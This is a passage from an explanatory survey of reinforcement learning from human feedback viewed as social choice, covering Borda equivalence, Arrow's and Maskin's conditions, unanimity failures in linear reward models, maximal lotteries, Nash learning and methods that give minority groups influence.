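Red therefore leads if green makes up more than a fifth of the draws, and blue leads if green makes up less. The leader depends on how often the developers' model produces green, which nobody ranks first, even though the voters' opinions are the same in both cases. For the same reason, adding near-duplicates of one answer can change how other answers rank.

Other uneven patterns of comparison can break the link with Borda altogether. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), which concerns public leaderboards where people vote between AI models, warns that the theorem may fail unless all pairs are compared equally often. In sport, this departure from Borda is an advantage of the Bradley–Terry model, because a team that has played only weak opponents shouldn't top the table on wins alone.

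Developers can't obtain every voting rule by such adjustments, because pairwise shares leave out part of each ballot. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda is essentially the only rule awarding points by rank position that can be computed from these shares. Plurality, for example, can't be, because the shares don't determine how many people put each option first. Copeland, which doesn't award points by rank position, can also be computed from the shares because it depends only on which option wins a majority in each pair.

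### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a person's judgment but isn't among the model's inputs, such as the annotator's identity, mood, random errors, or instructions. The theorem covers all of these, so a reward model can take a Borda count over different instructions as well as over different people.

Their main example is a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Suppose 80 per cent of users are well off and lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20 per cent gain 10. The average user gains 1.2 units from the mention, but four in five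 comparisons favour leaving it out. A majority vote would give the same result, so the problem isn't specific to Borda. The comparisons don't measure how much each person gains or loses, and the reward model has no data on which users are poor.

The remedy they propose, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation, here written d, for each answer. It takes the probability that a beats b to be

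Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(d(a)² + d(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores. A wide spread suggests that people, or instructions, disagree about the answer. Unlike ordinary statistical uncertainty, this spread need not shrink as the data grow.

They tested the method on Anthropic's public data set of chatbot comparisons, half of which concern helpfulness and half harmlessness. The models were versions of Llama-2-7B, a small language model from 2023. The test used 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour.

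| Reward model | Scores harmful answer higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One score, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score, both kinds of label | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Ten-value distribution, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten-value distribution, first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributions revealed the conflict. In the mean-and-deviation version, differences between the answers accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in scores with helpfulness labels and 77 per cent with harmlessness labels, but only 53 per cent when the two were mixed. However, learning a distribution did not by itself reduce the harmful choices. When answers were judged by their average scores, the new models did worse than the ordinary one. The improvement came from judging each answer by the bottom of its range, which penalises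 answers that score very badly under either set of labels.

That rule is sensible for dangerous requests but less obviously right for the Pell Grant example, where a minority badly needs an answer that most people would rather skip. The test was also somewhat artificial. In the original data, models could often predict from the prompt which instructions applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the comparisons under the opposite instructions. Real disagreement between annotators may be harder to detect.

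### Whether reward learning is really voting

The claim that reward learning is a Borda election rests on three premises, each open to objection: that disagreement between annotators is real and not noise, that the data are complete, and that each score is free to vary.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) surveys RLHF as a problem of statistical inference from noisy and varied feedback. If annotators are all trying to judge the same thing, such as whether a proof is correct, a three-to-two split is evidence about the answer and there is nothing to vote on. The arithmetic is the same whether their judgments are treated as votes or as evidence. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if the variation around each option's average benefit is independent and follows the same well-behaved distribution for every option, the fitted ranking matches the ranking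 by average benefit. In that case it makes little difference whether one calls the procedure voting or estimation.

It does matter when disagreement is systematic. Asking the same people the same question again would help separate systematic disagreement from random error, since random errors should change more between askings than settled opinions do. For many of the questions people ask chatbots, such as those about politics or manners, it would be surprising if all disagreement were error.

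Completeness is harder to defend. Xiao and colleagues point out that developers usually pay for only one judgment per pair, because a second would double the cost. Every recorded share is then 0 or 1, as with majority labels, and they prove that the model ranks a Condorcet winner first if the data contain one. They offer this to explain why RLHF works well in practice.

However, the winner in the recorded labels may not be the winner in the population. Suppose a different randomly chosen person judges each of the three colour pairs. Red always beats green, while blue wins each of its two comparisons with 60 per cent probability. Blue comes first 36 per cent of the time, red comes first 40 per cent of the time, and all three tie the other 24 per cent. Averaged over many such draws, red wins 1.4 comparisons and blue 1.2, the same as the Borda figures. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't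 show that RLHF follows majorities among the people it samples from.

The premise of free scores also fails, since a neural network uses the same parameters to score every answer. Changing one score usually changes others, and the fitted model may even rank an answer below one that every annotator likes less. Yet much of the voting happens because the parameters are shared. In one procedure that OpenAI published, an annotator ranks four to nine answers to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons. If one person ranked all the answers to each prompt and the scores were completely free, the model would reproduce that person's ranking. Different people's judgments come into conflict because the model applies what it learns from one prompt to similar prompts. The Borda theorem describes an idealised version of this process, and a real reward model is unlikely to match it exactly.

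Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, list the differences between the two settings more fully.

| | Social choice | Learning preferences for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Fixed and finite | Unlimited, with people seeing only samples |
| Input | Often a full ranking from each of a fixed set of voters | Comparisons of a few options by people who may not represent the population |
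| Goal | A winner or a short list | A score for any option, including new ones |
| Evaluation | Axioms, or the welfare lost by the choice | Accuracy on new prompts and answers, or the quality of the trained system |

They separate two problems in RLHF: generalising from the judgments people gave to new answers, and combining judgments that conflict. Research has concentrated on generalising, which they consider reasonable only if annotators don't disagree in important ways. They also argue that some classical conditions have no clear counterpart in RLHF, such as the requirement that an option should win if most voters rank it first, because a reward model produces scores and doesn't pick a winner.

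These differences are reasons not to apply the theorems unchanged. But a developer still has to combine conflicting judgments, and one who ignores this ends up combining them in some way anyway. The point about winners is also weaker than it looks, because a developer does more than train a reward model.

### From scores to a model's answers

Developers use the fitted scores to train the language model, or policy. In the ideal case that Halpern and colleagues analyse, the trained model gives an answer y the probability

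π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(β·s(y)),

where π₀(y) is its probability under the original model and β measures how strongly training favours the reward. An answer's probability grows by a larger factor the higher its score, so the Borda ranking becomes a ranking of growth factors. It need not be the ranking of final probabilities.

Suppose the original model answers blue 60 per cent of the time, green 30 per cent and red 10 per cent. With the fitted colour scores and β = 1, red rises to about 16 per cent and blue to about 73 per cent. Red grows by a larger factor, but blue is still much more common. Maura-Rivero and colleagues find this compromise troubling in itself, because it mixes people's preferences with the tendencies of an unaligned model.

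Stronger training removes the original model's influence and magnifies the gaps between scores. If the three colours start with equal probabilities, their shares are as follows.

| Strength of training (β) | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 5 | 82% | 18% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 95% | 5% | under 0.1% |

At the highest setting, a 0.3-point lead in the reward model becomes a lead of about twenty to one. Although three of the five voters like blue best, the trained model hardly ever outputs it. Halpern and colleagues call this narrowing of a model's answers "preference collapse".

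A trained model can strongly favor one option even when the options tie. In Arrow's majority cycle, the ideal scores are equal, so the model would naturally split evenly between the options. Maura-Rivero and colleagues note that chance variations in training would probably leave one option slightly ahead. If the lead is 0.1 points and β is 50, the model produces that option about 150 times as often as either of the others. Nash learning trains the language model directly on pairwise preferences, so it doesn't use the single score that makes this possible.

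## Which of Arrow's conditions a learned model meets

Fitting a reward model turns people's preferences into a ranking by score, so by Arrow's theorem it must break at least one of his five conditions. Which ones it breaks depends on whether each option has its own score or a single set of parameters produces all the scores.

A learned preference model meets three of the conditions with little difficulty. With a small penalty on large scores, the logistic loss has a minimum for any set of comparisons, so every profile gives a result. No annotator is a dictator if several people judge each pair, because enough opposing judgments will reverse any ranking. The group ranking is also transitive because the model sorts options by a numerical score. But the model imposes transitivity on any data, so even Arrow's majority cycle comes out as a tie.

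### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

A reward model that learns a separate, unconstrained score for each option ranks the options as the Borda rule does, so it violates Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the colour example, red ranks above blue when the data include green, but removing green puts blue ahead.

Blue also takes the lead if red's two supporters move green to the bottom of their ballots, which is the kind of change Arrow's condition covers. In practice, a developer who deletes obviously bad answers from a data set may similarly change how the good ones rank against each other.

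*Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) argues that Arrow's independence condition is too strict. Maskin accepts the usual reason for the condition, to prevent spoilers. In his example, loosely based on the 2016 Republican primaries, 40 per cent of voters rank Trump over Kasich over Rubio, 25 per cent rank Rubio over Kasich over Trump, and 35 per cent rank Kasich over Trump over Rubio. Trump wins on first choices, although 60 per cent prefer Kasich to him, because Rubio takes first choices that would otherwise go to Kasich. The condition rules this out, but it also stops a voting rule from using any evidence of how strongly people prefer one option to another.

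Maskin's replacement is modified independence. It requires the group to rank x against y the same way in two profiles if each voter

- ranks x and y in the same order in both, and
- places the same number of other options between them in both.

The number of options a voter ranks between x and y matters because it is evidence of how strongly the voter prefers one to the other. Suppose an onlooker knows nothing in advance that distinguishes three options x, y and z, so that any assignment of utilities to them is as likely as the same utilities in another order. Maskin proves that the expected gap between a voter's utilities for x and y is then larger if the voter ranks z between them than if not. For instance, if the utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the expected gap is one half with z in between and one quarter otherwise.

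Two of the colour ballots rank green between red and blue, which suggests that these voters care more about the difference between red and blue than do the three who rank them next to each other. When the two voters move green to the bottom, that evidence disappears, and modified independence allows the group's ranking of red and blue to change. Modified independence still prevents spoilers like Rubio. No voter ranks Rubio between Trump and Kasich, so the group's ranking of those two can't depend on whether voters put Rubio at the top or the bottom.

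Maskin's main theorem is that the Borda rule is the only rule that satisfies modified independence along with six other requirements:

- It accepts any profile.
- It treats all voters alike.
- It treats all options alike.
- An option that rises on somebody's ballot never loses ground as a result, and the rise breaks a tie.
- The result is continuous in the shares of voters holding each ranking.
- If separate groups of voters each arrive at the same strict ranking, its top option also comes top when the groups merge.

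Nearly every standard voting rule meets these six, so Maskin regards modified independence as the property that sets Borda apart. His proof assumes a continuum of voters. *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to a finite number of voters by requiring that a small change in voters' preferences not affect the outcome too much.

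The requirement about merging groups is needed to single out the Borda rule. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules for three options that satisfy modified independence and unanimity, treat voters and options alike, and respond in the right direction when voters rank an option higher, yet are far from Borda. Modified independence is therefore a good defence of Borda against Arrow's objection, but it doesn't establish that Borda is the only reasonable choice. The Borda rule also lets one voter who ranks x two places above y cancel out two voters who rank y one place above x. As Maskin notes, none of his conditions mentions such comparisons between people, which arise from the conditions in combination.

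An idealised reward model satisfies modified independence because it follows Borda, but a model trained on majority labels does not. Arrow's three voters rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, so the majority labels form a cycle and all three options tie. If the third voter moves C from the top to the bottom, A beats both rivals and comes first alone, even though no voter has changed the order of A and B or the number of options between them. Under Borda, A and B remain tied, now with four points each.

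Maskin's argument that rankings reveal strength of preference is also weaker for chatbots than for elections. It assumes that nothing distinguishes the options beforehand, but a language model often produces several versions of one answer. If a voter ranks green between red and blue, and green is just a reworded blue, green's position is poor evidence that the voter strongly prefers red to blue.

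### Unanimity when options share parameters

With free scores, unanimity follows from the Borda rule because if every voter ranks x above y, every voter gives x more points than y. Real reward models don't have free scores, so they aren't guaranteed to satisfy unanimity.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case, which they call linear social choice. Each option has a list of known numerical features, x. A reward model has a list of weights, θ, and scores each option by the weighted sum θ·x. Each voter ranks the options in the same way, using their own unobserved weights. An aggregation rule takes the voters' rankings and must return a ranking that a single list of weights can produce. Developers often build reward models in a similar way, using a language model's internal representation of an answer as the features and fitting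 only a final linear layer.

For any convex, nondecreasing loss whose value can fall below its value at zero, such as the logistic loss, there are options and voters for which the model fitted by minimising that loss reverses a unanimous preference. This happens even though the model has every voter's complete ranking and every voter's preferences are of the linear form it assumes. In the same examples, the model also violates pairwise majority consistency, which requires that if a majority agrees with some ranking on every pair, and the model can produce that ranking, it does so.

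*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure with one voter and three options. In a numerical version of the example, each option has two features, with a at (1, 0), b at (0, 0) and c at (−0.1, 0.1). The voter gives the first feature a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1, so a is worth 0.5, b is worth 0 and c is worth 0.05. The voter therefore ranks them a, c, b. Because there is one voter, these preferences are unanimous.

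Suppose the model can use any two weights whose squares add up to 1. The voter's own weights, scaled to meet this constraint, are about (0.45, 0.89). They rank all three options correctly, but they don't minimise the logistic loss.

| Comparison | Loss with the voter's weights | Loss with the best-fitting weights |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| a over c | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| c over b | 0.67 | 0.74 |
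| Total | 1.68 | 1.34 |

With the best-fitting weights, about (1.00, 0.06), a scores 1.00, b scores 0 and c scores −0.09. The model therefore ranks b above c, although the only voter prefers c to b. Putting nearly all the weight on the first feature more than doubles a's lead over the other two, which reduces the loss by about 0.40. Reversing b and c adds only 0.07 to the loss because their features are so similar.

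Without the limit on the size of the weights, the model could multiply the voter's own weights by a large number and separate all three pairs. When voters disagree, the weights stay small without an explicit limit, because any large gap between two scores incurs a heavy loss from the voters who prefer the lower-scoring option.

Hollender and Kraiczy also construct a case with three voters, four options and no limit on the weights. Two voters prefer whichever option has more of the first feature, and the third prefers whichever has more of the second. One option has slightly more of both features than another, so all three voters prefer it. The voters disagree about every other pair, and Hollender and Kraiczy place the other two options so that the best-fitting weights are close to −1 for both features. The model therefore gives the unanimously preferred option the lower score.

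In these examples, the two misordered options are nearly identical, so choosing the wrong one does little harm. The harm could be greater when the model scores new options. Training a language model to maximise a reward with weights of −1 and −1 would push both features down, although no voter wants less of either.

A more flexible model doesn't remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can also fail when the score is a polynomial in the features, whatever its maximum degree. Their construction always uses three voters and two features, with 4 options for degree one, 8 for degree two and 112 for degree ten. They prove a similar result for neural networks with bounded parameters and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, and conjecture that it extends to transformers, the networks behind current language models.

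For any particular set of options, a flexible enough model can set each option's score freely, which restores unanimity. The theorems show that for each fixed model size, some other set of options will cause unanimity to fail, but not how often this happens with real data.

Hundreds of annotators will rarely all agree, so a failure to respect unanimity may matter little in practice. Halpern and colleagues reply that unanimous agreement is the strongest possible signal of consensus, and that no standard voting rule ignores it. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest treating written principles, rather than people, as the voters. If a developer has only three principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, one answer will often be better than another on all three, and a reward model that scores the worse answer higher is defective.

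### Two ways to restore unanimity

Hollender and Kraiczy address the problem by changing the data. The difference between two options' features gives their comparison a direction and a length in feature space. In the one-voter example, two long comparisons pointing in nearly the same direction outweigh a short one pointing elsewhere. They prove that a linear reward model respects every unanimous preference, even for options not in the data, if the comparisons cover all directions uniformly and have the same length, and at least two voters have different directions of preference.

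The proof works because, on such data, each voter's loss depends only on the size of the model's weights and the angle between them and the voter's own weights. If a model contradicts a unanimous preference, one can turn its weights towards every voter's at once without changing their size. This lowers every voter's loss, so the original weights weren't the best fit.

Developers can easily make the lengths equal by rescaling each difference before computing the loss. This matters because unanimity can fail when the directions are uniform but the lengths are unequal. Covering all directions is much harder when there are thousands of features and the answers are whatever a language model writes. Reweighting can help with directions that are rare in the data, but not with those that are missing. Uniform data also does not restore pairwise majority consistency. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that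 this is a loss, because if the voters form two like-minded blocs, the condition makes the model switch entirely from one bloc's weights to the other's when the other becomes the majority, even though a compromise may be better.

Ge and colleagues change the rule instead. One might hope that training on majority labels would help, and it does secure pairwise majority consistency. But they prove that in the linear model, no rule that depends only on which option wins each majority contest can guarantee unanimity. Their alternative, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, adds unanimity as a separate restriction:

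1. Count how many rivals each option beats by majority, as the Copeland rule does.
2. Consider only the rankings that some list of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. There is always at least one, because each voter's own ranking qualifies.
3. Give first place to the option with the highest count among those that can come first in such a ranking.
4. Fill second place in the same way, given the first, and continue to the end.

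The rule satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. It ranks an option first if most voters do, and a winning option stays first if a voter moves it up their ballot. But applying the rule requires knowing which option wins each majority contest and which preferences are unanimous. Developers with one judgment per pair don't have this information. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating it by sampling or by first fitting a model to each voter. The number of linear programs to solve grows with the square of the number of options, so 10,000 options could require solving on the order of a hundred million programs.

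The rule also lacks separability, so two groups of voters who would each produce the same ranking may produce a different one together. A linear version of the Kemeny rule, which picks the available ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters, satisfies separability but not unanimity, and modifying it to satisfy unanimity makes it lose separability. Ge and colleagues present their work as a way to compare methods and don't claim that their rule would train better chatbots.

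### Whether linear preferences escape the theorem

Single-peaked preferences avoid Arrow's result because they exclude the profiles that cause majority cycles. Other restrictions on preferences can do the same. Dasgupta and Maskin (1998) show in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* that simple majority rule satisfies unanimity, independence and three other standard conditions under a wider range of such restrictions than essentially any other rule. Assuming that each voter's utility is a weighted sum of known features also severely restricts preferences. Ten options can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, but a weighted sum of two features can produce at most 90 of these rankings.

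However, these few rankings include the ones that produce cycles. Let A have features (0, 0), B (1, 0) and C (0, 1). A voter with weights (−1, −2) ranks them A, B, C. Weights of (2, 1) give B, C, A, and weights of (−1, 1) give C, A, B. These are the rankings of Arrow's three voters, all produced by linear models. Weighted sums can produce every ranking of three options that don't lie on one line in feature space, so Arrow's proof applies unchanged to those three options. Linearity prevents cycles if there is only one feature, since voters can then only want more or less of it.

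Linearity also restricts the group's ranking, which makes the problem harder. Ge and colleagues give an example in which majorities rank all the options without a cycle, but no single list of weights can produce that ranking.

A reward model's features can hide a cycle in people's preferences by making the options indistinguishable. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. The first is embedding loss, which arises when the features merge answers that people treat differently, and the second is agreement cost, which arises when no set of scores fits the preferences among answers the features still distinguish.

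In their example, two thirds of people prefer the first of three answers to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Two yes-or-no features describe each answer. A model that uses only one of them can't distinguish the first answer from the third, so it has to score them equally. This removes both the cycle and the preference for the third answer over the first from its data. A model that uses both features can distinguish all three answers, so it has to fit the cycle. No scores can do this, because score differences around a loop always add up to zero, while the log odds around this cycle add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08.

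Single-peaked preferences produce no majority cycles. Coarse features are a poor substitute because they leave the cycle in people's opinions and only prevent the model from representing it.

Dong and colleagues tested the division on simulated data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgments of chatbot dialogues. As the number of dimensions grew, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest in the middle. They conclude that richer features can make a reward model worse. But if scores can be any function of the features, adding features can't raise the lowest achievable total, because the model can ignore them and reproduce the earlier fit. In their three-answer example, the best total is about 0.057 per pair with either one feature or two, and only its classification as embedding loss or agreement cost changes. The minimum in the middle must therefore come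 from something else, such as limits on the scores or imperfect fitting. The division is still useful because it separates errors that better features can fix from disagreement that they can't.

### What the theorem rules out

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, concludes from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule can align AI systems through a democratic process. He also concludes from Sen's theorem about individual rights that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible".

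An example with two people, Anna and Ben, and three possible outputs illustrates Sen's theorem. Anna ranks the outputs 3, 1, 2 and has the right to decide between 3 and 1. Ben ranks them 1, 2, 3 and has the right to decide between 2 and 3. Anna's right excludes output 1, and Ben's excludes output 3. Unanimity excludes output 2, because both prefer 1 to it, so no output remains. Sen's theorem holds, but Mishra's own example fails to illustrate it because the second person ranks the outputs 2, 3, 1, and output 2 then violates neither person's rights nor unanimity.

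Sen's result matters most where everyone must receive the same output. A chatbot can answer Anna and Ben differently, so their rights need not conflict if each has a right only over the answers they see. Mishra similarly recommends building systems for particular groups and tasks instead of one for everybody. The difficulty remains for behaviour that affects other people, such as whether the chatbot will help someone harass a neighbour, but few people would call that a private matter.

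Arrow's theorem shows that every rule gives up at least one of his conditions. This makes every rule undemocratic only if democracy requires all of them. Borda treats voters equally and respects unanimous preferences, and it fails only independence, which Maskin gives a good reason to relax. Mishra is right that this leaves several defensible rules, which can give different results from the same judgments.

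Others reply that the classical setting is too different for much to follow from the theorem. Besides the need to generalise, Halpern and colleagues point out that the behaviour of the language model trained on the reward model matters most in the end. A reward model could meet every condition and still produce a chatbot that doesn't. An and Du add that classical guarantees cover the worst case, regardless of which preferences actually occur. They argue that in learned systems, conditions such as equal treatment of voters become features of a network's design, terms in its loss function, or tests to run after training. They also warn that a condition imposed only as a penalty in the loss may fail without anyone noticing, and that an objective can contain value judgments its designers never intended.

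Arrow's theorem still holds despite these replies. In practice, a developer chooses between its conditions by deciding which answers to compare, how to label them and which features to use. These choices affect Mishra's most practical proposal, that companies publish their voting rule in a model's documentation. A useful disclosure would have to describe the comparison data and the model as well as the loss function, because the same logistic loss follows Borda on individual judgments and Copeland on majority labels. With shared parameters, the loss may not preserve even a unanimous preference.

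## Rules chosen or trained on purpose

In ordinary reward modelling, the voting rule is a side effect of decisions about data. A developer can instead choose the rule first and design the training around it. A developer can also train a neural network to act as the voting rule, using examples of an existing rule or the conditions a good rule should meet.

### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery picks an option at random, with probabilities set so that no other lottery beats it on average in pairwise majority comparison. The comparison uses the majority margin for each pair of options x and y, which is the share of voters who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. Kreweras introduced the idea in the 1960s, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984.

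Suppose 100 voters rank three options as follows.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 35 | A, B, C |
| 25 | B, C, A |
| 20 | C, A, B |
| 20 | C, B, A |

A beats B by 55 to 45, B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 65 to 35. The margins are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and they form a cycle. Now imagine a game like rock-paper-scissors, in which two players each name an option and the loser pays the winner the margin between them. A player who always names the same option will lose to anyone who notices. A maximal lottery is a way of mixing the options that never loses on average, whatever the opponent does. In this cycle it breaks even against each option:

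- against A: 0.3·p(C) = 0.1·p(B)
- against B: 0.1·p(A) = 0.2·p(C)
- against C: 0.2·p(B) = 0.3·p(A)

The solution assigns probability 1/3 to A, 1/2 to B and 1/6 to C. Each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a maximal lottery exists, and a linear program can find it. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability, so the five colour voters get blue. Halpern and colleagues add that the rule has the best possible worst-case welfare guarantee for this kind of data.

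In this cycle, the lottery picks A twice as often as C, even though A comes last under Borda, while C ties with B for first and has the most first choices (40). If five of the voters who rank C, B, A move A up to second place, A's margin over B rises to 0.2, but its probability falls from 33 to 29 per cent. The rule therefore violates monotonicity, the condition that an option never loses probability by rising on somebody's ballot. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the rule's defects.

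Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries partly because of a 2020 theorem by Brandl and Brandt, which shows that they are the only probabilistic rule satisfying versions of Arrow's conditions. This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, which is about rankings. The probabilistic version of independence is weaker than it may sound. A can be certain to win when only A and B are available, yet become less likely to win than B when C is added. Removing an option is sure to be harmless only if the lottery never picks it, as with green in the colour example.

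### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback applies the same game to language models. Developers fit a model that takes two answers and predicts how likely a random person is to prefer the first. Such a model can represent a cycle. They then look for the policy π that does best against its strongest opponent:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′),

where P(π beats π′) is the probability that a random person prefers an answer from π to one from π′. With no ties, this probability is one half plus half the expected majority margin, so the best policy for a single prompt is exactly a maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that the result survives ties if people who are indifferent choose at random. Nobody can list every possible answer, so in practice the language model trains against versions of itself.

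They tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, with 2,048 simulated comparisons of colours. For the five colour voters, ordinary RLHF almost always produced red, while the Nash method almost always produced blue. When green was not an option, both methods produced blue. When the simulated voters formed a symmetrical cycle, RLHF settled on green, while the Nash method produced each colour about a third of the time. The experiment confirms the theory for one prompt with three one-word answers, but it provides little evidence of how well self-play finds the equilibrium among long answers.

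Developers normally add a penalty for drifting from the original model, as in RLHF. The modified game has a unique equilibrium, in which

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(P(y beats π)/τ),

where π₀ is the original model and τ is the strength of the penalty. This is no longer a maximal lottery. Suppose the only answers are red and blue, 60 per cent of people prefer blue, and the original model says blue 10 per cent of the time. The trained model says blue 23 per cent of the time when τ is 0.1, 45 per cent when τ is 0.05, and over 99.9 per cent when τ is 0.01. The majority's favourite takes over only when the penalty is weak, so a developer who advertises the voting rule should also publish τ.

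### Objections to random choice

A lottery doesn't resolve a majority cycle. If the draw produces A, 65 of the 100 voters would have preferred C, and they may reasonably ask why chance should decide. Two people who ask a chatbot the same question can also get opposing answers by chance alone.

Repeated draws create a further problem when one of the answers is dangerous. If that answer has probability 1/6, a user who asks ten times has an 84 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A lottery between refusing and helping with a dangerous request will therefore eventually help almost anyone who keeps asking.

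The usual defence of choosing at random is that a fixed choice within a cycle is just as arbitrary and favours the same people every time. Language models already draw their answers at random, and variety is useful when they suggest a colour or a story idea. The defence seems right for matters of taste, but it is much less convincing for a single decision that binds everyone.

Maximal lotteries also use chance less than their name suggests. If 51 per cent of people prefer one of two answers, that answer gets all the probability, and if its support falls by two points, the other answer gets it all. Kim and colleagues criticise both RLHF and Nash learning for this. Other methods give minorities some influence even when there is a clear majority.

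### Three ways to give minorities influence

Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer one answer and 30 per cent prefer another, and each group gains 1 unit from its favourite and nothing from the other.

| Aim | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reward, without a penalty | 100% | 0% |
| Maximal lottery | 100% | 0% |
| Protect the worst-off group | 50% | 50% |
| Influence in proportion to size | 70% | 30% |
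| Sample from a mixture that matches the disagreement | 70% | 30% |

MaxMin-RLHF, published in 2024, protects the worst-off group. Kim and colleagues describe it as maximising the minimum satisfaction across groups of annotators, which requires identifying the groups. According to Halpern and colleagues, developers typically cluster annotators by demographics or by patterns in their choices, then fit a reward model to each cluster. Training a language model on the lowest average reward among the groups, rather than the overall average, prevents any group's interests from being outvoted.

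The drawback is that the method ignores the size of each group. The split in the table would still be 50–50 if the groups were 99 and 1 per cent of the population, so the result depends heavily on how the developer draws the groups. The method also needs a common baseline for the groups' scores. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant lowers well-off students' score by 1 unit and raises poorer students' score by 10. If both groups start at zero, mentioning it lowers the minimum to −1, so the method leaves it out. If the well-off start at 10, mentioning it raises the minimum from 0 to 9. Comparisons reveal only differences between scores, so they can't determine these starting levels.

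Kim and colleagues aim for proportional influence without labelled groups, and define a group as everyone with the same first choice. The obvious proportional rule is random dictatorship, which draws a voter at random and chooses that voter's favourite. On the 100 ballots above, it gives A 35 per cent, B 25 per cent and C 40 per cent. But pairwise data don't determine first choices. If half the voters rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A, every pair ties. Every pair also ties if half rank B, A, C and half rank C, A, B, although B now has half the first choices and A has none.

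Their method therefore uses an upper limit on the share of people whose favourite is x. These people prefer x to every rival, so their share can't exceed x's worst pairwise result. The method gives each option a probability proportional to its limit. On the 100 ballots, the limits are 35 for A, 45 for B and 40 for C. These add up to 120, so A gets 29 per cent, B 38 per cent and C 33 per cent. Supporters of A and C get five sixths of their proportional share, and supporters of B get one and a half times theirs.

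Kim and colleagues prove that with M options, no method based on pairwise data can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its proportional share. When all pairs tie, any option could have half of the first choices, but at least one option must get a probability of 1/M or less. With 20 options, a method can guarantee each group at most a tenth of its share.

Proportional influence is also incompatible with always electing a Condorcet winner, since that gives nothing to groups whose favourite is another option. Kim and colleagues add a parameter that moves gradually from their proportional rule to the maximin rule, which elects the option with the best worst pairwise result. In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional rule gave every group at least 49 per cent of its share on average. People preferred its picks to a random film 60 per cent of the time, compared with 78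 per cent for RLHF and 77 per cent for Nash learning, but those two methods left some groups with nothing.

The method gave weaker results when used to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model. With ten colours as answers, the worst-served group got 9 per cent of its share, against zero under direct preference optimisation, a common alternative to RLHF that needs no separate reward model. The win rate over the original model fell from 86 to 62 per cent. On ordinary prompts, with judgments supplied by GPT-4.1, the method raised the worst-served group's figure from 38 to 50 per cent when groups differed over style, but only from 13 to 14 per cent when they differed over expertise. The definition is also based only on first choices, so a group whose favourite loses gets no credit for a good second choice.

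*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which shares four authors with Halpern and colleagues' survey, keeps several weighted reward models instead of merging them. If 60 per cent of people prefer one answer to another, models with about 60 per cent of the weight should score that answer higher. Reproducing the two-to-one majorities among Arrow's three voters requires three models with equal weights, each ranking the options as one of the voters does. The method doesn't need annotators to be sorted into groups.

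Such a mixture can be fairly small. A hundred rankings drawn at random from the population typically match the share for any given pair to within 5 percentage points. But the models needn't correspond to opinions that anyone holds. The two tied electorates above have the same pairwise shares, so a mixture fitted to one could consist entirely of rankings from the other.

The mixture also does not make the group's decision. Halpern and colleagues list ways to make it: show the user several answers, write a consensus statement, let the user select a viewpoint, or sample a model at random. These lead to very different products. A chatbot that shows several answers tells its user about the disagreement, while one that selects the viewpoint closest to the user's may hide it.

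### Neural networks trained on existing rules

All these methods apply rules that people wrote down. A neural network can also learn a rule that takes a set of ballots and returns a winner. This could save time, since finding the winner under rules such as Kemeny can take impractically long in large elections. It may also be useful when nobody knows which rule is best for a given purpose.

In *Learning to Elect*, Anil and Bao (2021) trained networks with about 10 million parameters on simulated elections with up to 99 voters and 29 candidates. Their main designs treat the ballots as an unordered set, so reordering the voters can't change the winner. This guarantees anonymity, the condition that a rule treats all voters alike.

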